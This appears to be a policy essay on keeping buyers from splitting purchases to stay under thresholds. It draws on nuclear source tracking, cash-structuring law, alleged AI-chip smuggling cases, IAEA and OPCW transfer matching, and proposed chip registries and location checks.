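The NRC's national register, which began operating around the start of 2009, tracks Category 1 and 2 sources. A proposal to add Category 3 failed that year because the NRC's commissioners split evenly. At the end of 2021, the commissioners told their staff to prepare a rule on checking buyers' licences for smaller amounts. In 2022, GAO urged the NRC to immediately require sellers to confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator, instead of waiting for that rule.

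All three tests relied at some point on an altered or forged licence, so they tested document checks as much as the lack of an aggregation rule. The 2016 test comes closest to a plain split shipment. Each seller received one moderate order without knowing about the other, and nobody was responsible for adding the two together. If both had reported their sales to the regulator under the buyer's name, the regulator could have seen the total. The tests are few, and GAO designed them to find weaknesses, so they show that a determined buyer can accumulate material this way but not how often anyone does.

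### Cash deposits and split orders

Regulators have dealt with splitting longest in American cash reporting. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A bank must separately total the deposits and the withdrawals it knows one person has made in a business day, so two $6,000 deposits on the same day count as $12,000. But a customer who deposits $9,000 a day for five days puts in $45,000 without exceeding the threshold.

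Instead of lengthening the counting period, Congress made it a crime in 1986 to structure transactions, which means dividing them to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cashier's cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. Prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

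Banks must also report suspicious patterns of smaller transactions, from $5,000 in total, so investigators can find structuring without relying on the depositor. The rule has also caught people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized nearly $33,000 from an Iowa restaurant owner who regularly deposited less than $10,000, and returned it the following year. The Treasury's inspector general for taxes reported in 2017 that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten structuring cases it sampled. By then the IRS had stopped most seizures of legal money for structuring alone, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019.

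A ban on splitting chip orders would raise the same difficulty. Data centre companies have good reasons to take chips in instalments, such as an unfinished building, a power connection that arrives in stages or a limited credit line. If the authority treats every series of deliveries just below the threshold as evidence of evasion, most of the companies it flags will have legitimate reasons like these.

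Exception LVS uses both methods. Besides setting a yearly cap, it forbids exporters to split an order that exceeds the limit or present it as several orders, and it forbids exporters and buyers to structure orders to fit the limit. If the limit is $5,000, a customer who orders $12,000 worth of equipment can't receive it in three $4,000 parcels, even though the yearly cap is $60,000. Three separate $4,000 orders, placed a month apart, are legal.

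BIS makes the ban easier to enforce by defining an order as a message in which a foreign buyer expresses an intention to import. The kinds, quantities and prices must be final before the goods leave. An investigator can therefore compare the buyer's emails with the invoices instead of guessing at a plan from the shipping dates. A chip treaty could use the same definition, but it would cover only buyers who put the full order in writing.

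### What the chip smuggling cases show

The United States had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of what follows is allegation that courts have not yet tested.

The largest scheme relied on one buyer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming to be the end user. The conspirators then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. Auditors and US officials who came to check found non-working replicas with serial number stickers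 on them.

Others also ordered in bulk. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order placed in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company for 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, at about $170 million. The chip maker could not verify the end user and the sale fell through, as did a later attempt to buy 500 servers through a second Thai company. In a Californian case, prosecutors allege more than $300 million in smuggled hardware. One lot, 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and soon afterwards to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

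In a Florida case involving smaller lots, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that a front company registered as an estate agent exported 400 A100s in two shipments. Law enforcement agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

The next table compares these lots with two Diffusion Rule limits, 3.2 million TPP for notice of one shipment and 26.9 million TPP for one buyer in a year. It assumes that each server or supercomputer has eight chips, that the chips in the two largest lots are H100s, and that the spring 2025 servers each cost the same as those in the Californian order.

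| Lot | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Above 3.2 million? | Above 26.9 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 H200s | 50 | 0.8 million | No | No |
| Ten H100 supercomputers | 80 | 1.3 million | No | No |
| 400 A100s, both shipments | 400 | 2.0 million | No | No |
| 27 H100 servers | 216 | 3.4 million | Yes | No |
| 600 servers for Thailand | 4,800 | 76 million | Yes | Yes |
| Servers diverted in spring 2025 | 14,500 | 229 million | Yes | Yes |

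All three lots below both limits come from the Florida case, and together they amount to about 15% of one buyer's yearly allowance. The Florida conspirators apparently bought little because they had little money, having received less than $4 million from China. By value, nearly all the hardware in these four cases moved, or would have moved, in large orders through front companies.

Another network's methods more closely resemble splitting among recipients. In a Texas investigation, prosecutors say smugglers obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers (people who buy on someone else's behalf), who claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in several US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* gives no lot sizes,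 so it is unclear whether the purchasers were dividing one order or only hiding its destination. In a related case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

But quantity made no legal difference on any of these routes. An exporter needed a licence to send even one of these chips to China but, until November 2026, could send any number to an ordinary customer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without one. Splitting an order would have added paperwork and brought no legal advantage, so the cases can't show whether smugglers would split orders if a limit existed. The Diffusion Rule's allowance would have given some evidence, but BIS never enforced it.

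The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators notice a company that suddenly buys $2.5 billion of servers more easily than 50 chips in a freight parcel. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because most of the trade leaves no public record. Small lots may make up a good part of that trade.

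The cases show that creating a false buyer is fairly easy and that a single one can handle an enormous number of chips. Under a notification rule, one option for such a buyer would be to let the seller give notice. The notice would correctly name the buyer, the warehouse and the number of chips, but the onward shipment to China would stay secret. The authority would at least know that a little-known company was receiving tens of thousands of accelerators, and where to send inspectors. The dummy servers show that a visit may still fail, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering.

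The other choice is to split the purchases among more front companies. At the price in the Californian order, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 H100s in servers. Under a limit of 1,700 a year for each consignee, the conspirators would have needed about 21 unconnected companies over the two calendar years, instead of the one they used. Each would need its own bank account, premises and papers, and would have to pass the seller's checks, which ended the $170 million Thai order. If each company had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all 21 would pass is 0.9^21, or about 11%.

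That estimate depends on the authority treating connected companies as one once it finds the connection. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over possible diversion to China, shows how hard this can be. Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary continued to receive large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and prosecutors have announced no charges. These two companies were openly related, but a splitter would choose companies whose links appear in no register. The authority could then connect them only through shared addresses, payments or serial numbers.

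## What is recorded about transfers below the threshold

An authority can connect a buyer's small purchases only if somebody has recorded them. For any threshold that triggers advance notice, this leads to a short argument:

1. Transfers below the threshold can add up to an amount that matters.
2. The authority gets no advance notice of these transfers.
3. Without another record, it cannot tell that they have added up.
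4. The threshold is therefore safe only if the authority also receives a record of the smaller transfers.

Small transfers can clearly add up. Eight states could each send a kilogram of plutonium to one customer, and buyers can link chips into clusters. The argument is weaker where it assumes that only a transfer record would reveal the total, because an authority that regularly counted every holder's stock would notice one that was growing. But an authority cannot count the stock of a buyer it doesn't know about, and satellites miss all but the largest data centres. Nobody added up the orders in the Government Accountability Office's covert purchases.

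A record also has to reach the authority in time for it to act, and someone has to compare the sender's record with the recipient's. Nuclear accounting comes closest to meeting both requirements.

### Nuclear material: a report from each side

The one-effective-kilogram limit in INFCIRC/153 applies to advance notice of transfers but not to inventory change reports. Each state must keep accounts of its nuclear material and send the IAEA one of these reports whenever material enters or leaves a material balance area (a plant, or part of one, where operators measure everything that comes in and goes out).

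Suppose a plant sends 100 kilograms of uranium at 4% to a customer abroad. That is 0.16 effective kilograms, so nobody has to tell the IAEA beforehand. The accounts work as follows:

1. The plant records the batch's name, its weight, its uranium-235 content, the date and the recipient.
2. The exporting government lists the shipment in an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of the month.
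3. The importing government reports the receipt, using the shipper's batch name and weights. If the customer's own measurement differs, the government sends a correction afterwards.
4. IAEA software looks for an export and an import that match.
5. IAEA staff try to pair the rest by hand, and ask governments about those they cannot pair.

A shipment on 1 March may not appear in a report until 30 April. That is soon enough for reactor fuel, which would take months to turn into weapon parts, but could be too late for eight separate one-kilogram shipments of plutonium metal, which would take days.

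The IAEA can also check the accounts and the advance notices against each other. If a state gives notice of a large export and then cancels it without telling the IAEA, the agency will probably write to ask why no inventory change followed, according to IAEA (2016), a guide for national authorities. Some states choose to give advance notice of transfers below the limit.

Exempt material is largely removed from the accounts. States can have small holdings exempted, and INFCIRC/153 also allows exemptions for gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium in instrument sensors, and for plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off too much heat to be practical in a weapon. The state has to request the exemption and report it as an inventory change, so the IAEA knows when the material left the accounts. Under the Additional Protocol, states also report each year on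 their larger exempt holdings and how they use them.

### How well the reports match

The IAEA sends governments statements of mismatches, but leaves out those at or below the amounts it set for a single transaction in a letter of February 1985. Both states must still report these transactions. The next table compares the amounts with the limit for advance notice, converting fissile content to total uranium at the enrichments shown.

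| Material | Advance notice above | IAEA raises a mismatch above | Second amount as a share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 16 g | 0.2% |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.2 kg | 56 g | 0.2% |
| Uranium at 4% | 625 kg | 3.75 kg | 0.2% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 20 kg | 0.2% |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | 30 kg | 0.15% |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 40 kg | 0.2% |

Except for depleted uranium, which the IAEA was reviewing in 2016, every amount is one five-hundredth of a significant quantity. Hiding 8 kilograms of plutonium in mismatches this small would take 500 transactions, and the IAEA would still have a report of each from at least one side.

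Matching transfer reports takes a lot of work. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) says that the IAEA received reports of about 500,000 transfers a year, and that its software could pair about 95% of the domestic ones but only 25% of the foreign ones. The paper doesn't give the split between domestic and foreign transfers. If one in ten crossed a border, staff would have had about 60,000 a year to examine, nearly two-thirds of them foreign.

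These percentages describe what the software can do alone, not the rate of missing material. Gilligan and colleagues recommended that the IAEA's annual safeguards report include statistics on unmatched transfers by country, which suggests that the report did not include them at the time. They also wrote that governments should not accept mismatches that stay unresolved for "months, years, or even decades".

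Most of the described causes of mismatches between exporters' and importers' reports are clerical. A customer may combine two deliveries into one batch with a new name, or a government may give the code of a plant that has closed. In one exercise, a ship breaks down and returns to port after the exporting state has already reported the delivery. Mismatches can also arise because nuclear-weapon states report voluntarily, so a shipper may report a transfer that the receiver leaves out. Reports of yellowcake can differ if the importer reports it as purified natural uranium and the exporter, who considers it less pure, does not include it in an inventory change report.

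Governments can prevent some mismatches by asking the sender and the receiver for the same data. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require a US company that receives plutonium or enriched uranium from abroad to fill in the supplier's part of the form as well as its own. The foreign government still reports separately, so the IAEA has an independent record of the transfer.

If neither government reports a shipment, there are no reports to match. But the exporting plant's books would then show more material than it has, and inspectors who measure its stock could find the shortfall. The transfer record is reliable partly because the IAEA also counts stocks.

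### Chemicals: yearly totals that disagree

The yearly declarations are the OPCW's only routine record of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals moving between members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A shipment that left on 2 January 2023 might not appear in one until the end of March 2024, almost 15 months later.

The Secretariat compares the exporters' yearly totals with the importers'. If one state declares exporting 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical found in cosmetics and cement additives, to a second state that declares importing 300, the Secretariat can ask both governments about the 200-tonne difference. It counts a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds the amount at which a factory would have to declare the chemical, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. One state could therefore leave a 25-tonne tanker out of its total without prompting a question.

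Exporters' and importers' figures have disagreed since the treaty's early years, partly because governments understood "import" and "export" differently. If a German company ships a chemical to Brazil through a warehouse in Rotterdam, Germany may declare an export to Brazil while Brazil declares an import from the Netherlands. In 2008, eleven years after the treaty came into force, its members agreed to count physical movements from one member's territory to another's and to leave out goods in transit.

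Two governments' declarations can differ even when they use common definitions. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January falls into different years in the two declarations. One government may count a mixture that the other considers too dilute to declare. Customs officers may also enter the wrong code, or a trading company may not know that it has to report.

Yearly totals are also harder to check than a list of shipments. If a government omits a 40-tonne sale and counts another 40-tonne sale twice, the errors cancel out and the totals still agree. When the totals disagree, neither government can tell from them which shipment caused the difference. Schedule 3 chemicals are traded in such large volumes that a discrepancy of a few hundred tonnes is far more likely to be bookkeeping than diversion. The declarations show the OPCW who trades with whom, but they are a weak way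 to find one suspicious sale.

### Who could record chip sales

For AI chips, several parties hold records. Makers know their first buyers, and the November 2026 US rule requires monthly reports of some shipments that need no licence. American exporters must also file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all see these filings. Together with licence applications, the filings can show how many chips a foreign buyer has received from the United States, but not how many it still has. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from certain data centres that it has approved in advance, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others.

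Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a fuller record. Chip owners and data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and each sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Inspectors would then check a random sample at each site. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible in under a year. (Aaron Scher later helped to write the draft treaty that left such a registry out.)

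Governments could register new chips at the factory, but Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the chips already in use. For those, governments would have to rely on owners to report them, backed by makers' sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a registry of serial numbers and owners that it could also use for spot checks. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner that had sent its chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

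A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If an owner has diverted half of its 2,000 chips, five random requests will include at least one missing chip about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). If it has diverted a tenth, the chance is 41%. Five requests would not be a great burden, because an owner of 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year after failures, judging by a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

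Reports of chip transfers should be easier to match than reports of nuclear material transfers, because a chip keeps its serial number, while a customer can merge two batches of uranium powder. If the seller and the buyer both report the serial number, software can pair the reports without comparing weights or dates. However, smugglers can copy a serial number onto a dummy, as they allegedly did in the $2.5 billion server case.

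### Checking where a chip is

A registry contains what owners report, so an authority also needs a way to check it. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Each chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another device cannot answer for it.

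The owner can delay the chip's answer, which makes the chip seem further away and its location harder to establish. To make a chip seem closer, a smuggler could use a faster connection than the authority assumed, take control of the server that does the timing, or extract the chip's key. The method doesn't work until the chip is connected, so it cannot detect diversion from a warehouse or during shipping.

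Avellar and Grunewald include this method among those that governments could introduce in about a year, and report that Nvidia is developing a version. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take two to four years. Much of the difference comes from the opponents they assume. Avellar and Grunewald also consider state-linked buyers, but they judge a method useful if it makes smuggling costlier. Scher and Thiergart assume a government that will spend billions to cheat, and they doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from it.

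The table sets out who would do what under these proposals.

| Record or check | Who reports | To whom | How soon | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export filings | Exporter | US government | Already in use | Later sales and current holdings |
| Ownership registry | Owners and data-centre operators | Central regulator | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart | Owners who don't register |
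| Return requests | Owners, by sending chips | BIS | About a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Chips missing from the registry |
| Response times | Owners or exporters, using makers' servers | BIS | One to four years | Chips in transit or offline |

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's planned law would require data centre operators to disclose their electricity use as well as chip imports, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He also wanted to know who was behind each data centre. By then 55 of the country's 117 approved projects were operating. The Digital Ministry expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*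 (2026).

Johari wants to stop re-exports. He said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad. Import figures would give the government a baseline. If a site had imported 10,000 chips and the government had issued permits to export 1,000 of them, 9,000 should still be in the country.

Electricity use could help to check that figure, but only if it is lower than expected. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 9,000 would draw about 12. If the site uses 3 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or gone. If it uses 20, the extra could come from undeclared chips or from ordinary servers. The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone.

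The minister did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a data centre could replace new chips with old ones and still report the right number. Under the plan as reported, data centres would also report their own imports, but in the minister's example the tenants imported the chips. The law would need to cover tenants too, or require operators to count every chip on the premises.

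### Cost, commercial secrecy and resale

One objection to all these checks is that BIS, which has few staff and old software, could not run them. Avellar and Grunewald would leave much of the work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. They would reserve site visits for high-risk exports and use software to compare most documents. They estimate that timing servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is only about 60 cents a year for each of the roughly 20 million advanced chips in existence. Site visits and a registry would cost more, but the chips are expensive enough to cover that.

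Data centres also have customers who expect secrecy. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements, and that companies which only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. He proposed a secure reporting channel that would let officials identify affected sites without exposing commercial information, according to The Straits Times. A chip registry would need less information than Malaysia is asking for, because it would record owners and locations but not the owners' customers. How quickly a chip responds can also confirm which country it is in without revealing its address. None of these measures helps with the US rule on remote access, which depends on who the customers are.

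Resale is the hardest problem. Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what a distributor does with chips afterwards unless they know it plans to divert them. A foreign reseller can break US law, but American officials would find it hard to follow its sales without help from its government. A registry run by BIS would likewise contain re-exports only if other countries cooperated.

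One way to get that cooperation is to make access to chips depend on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Members would first set up a chip registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits. Countries that can buy chips elsewhere, or that profit from reselling them, would have less reason to join.

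A registry could still be useful if some resales went unreported. If a chip was found with someone other than its registered owner, or did not respond to a check, the registry would show its last recorded owner, and investigators could start with that company's sales records. They would not have this starting point for a chip that was never registered.
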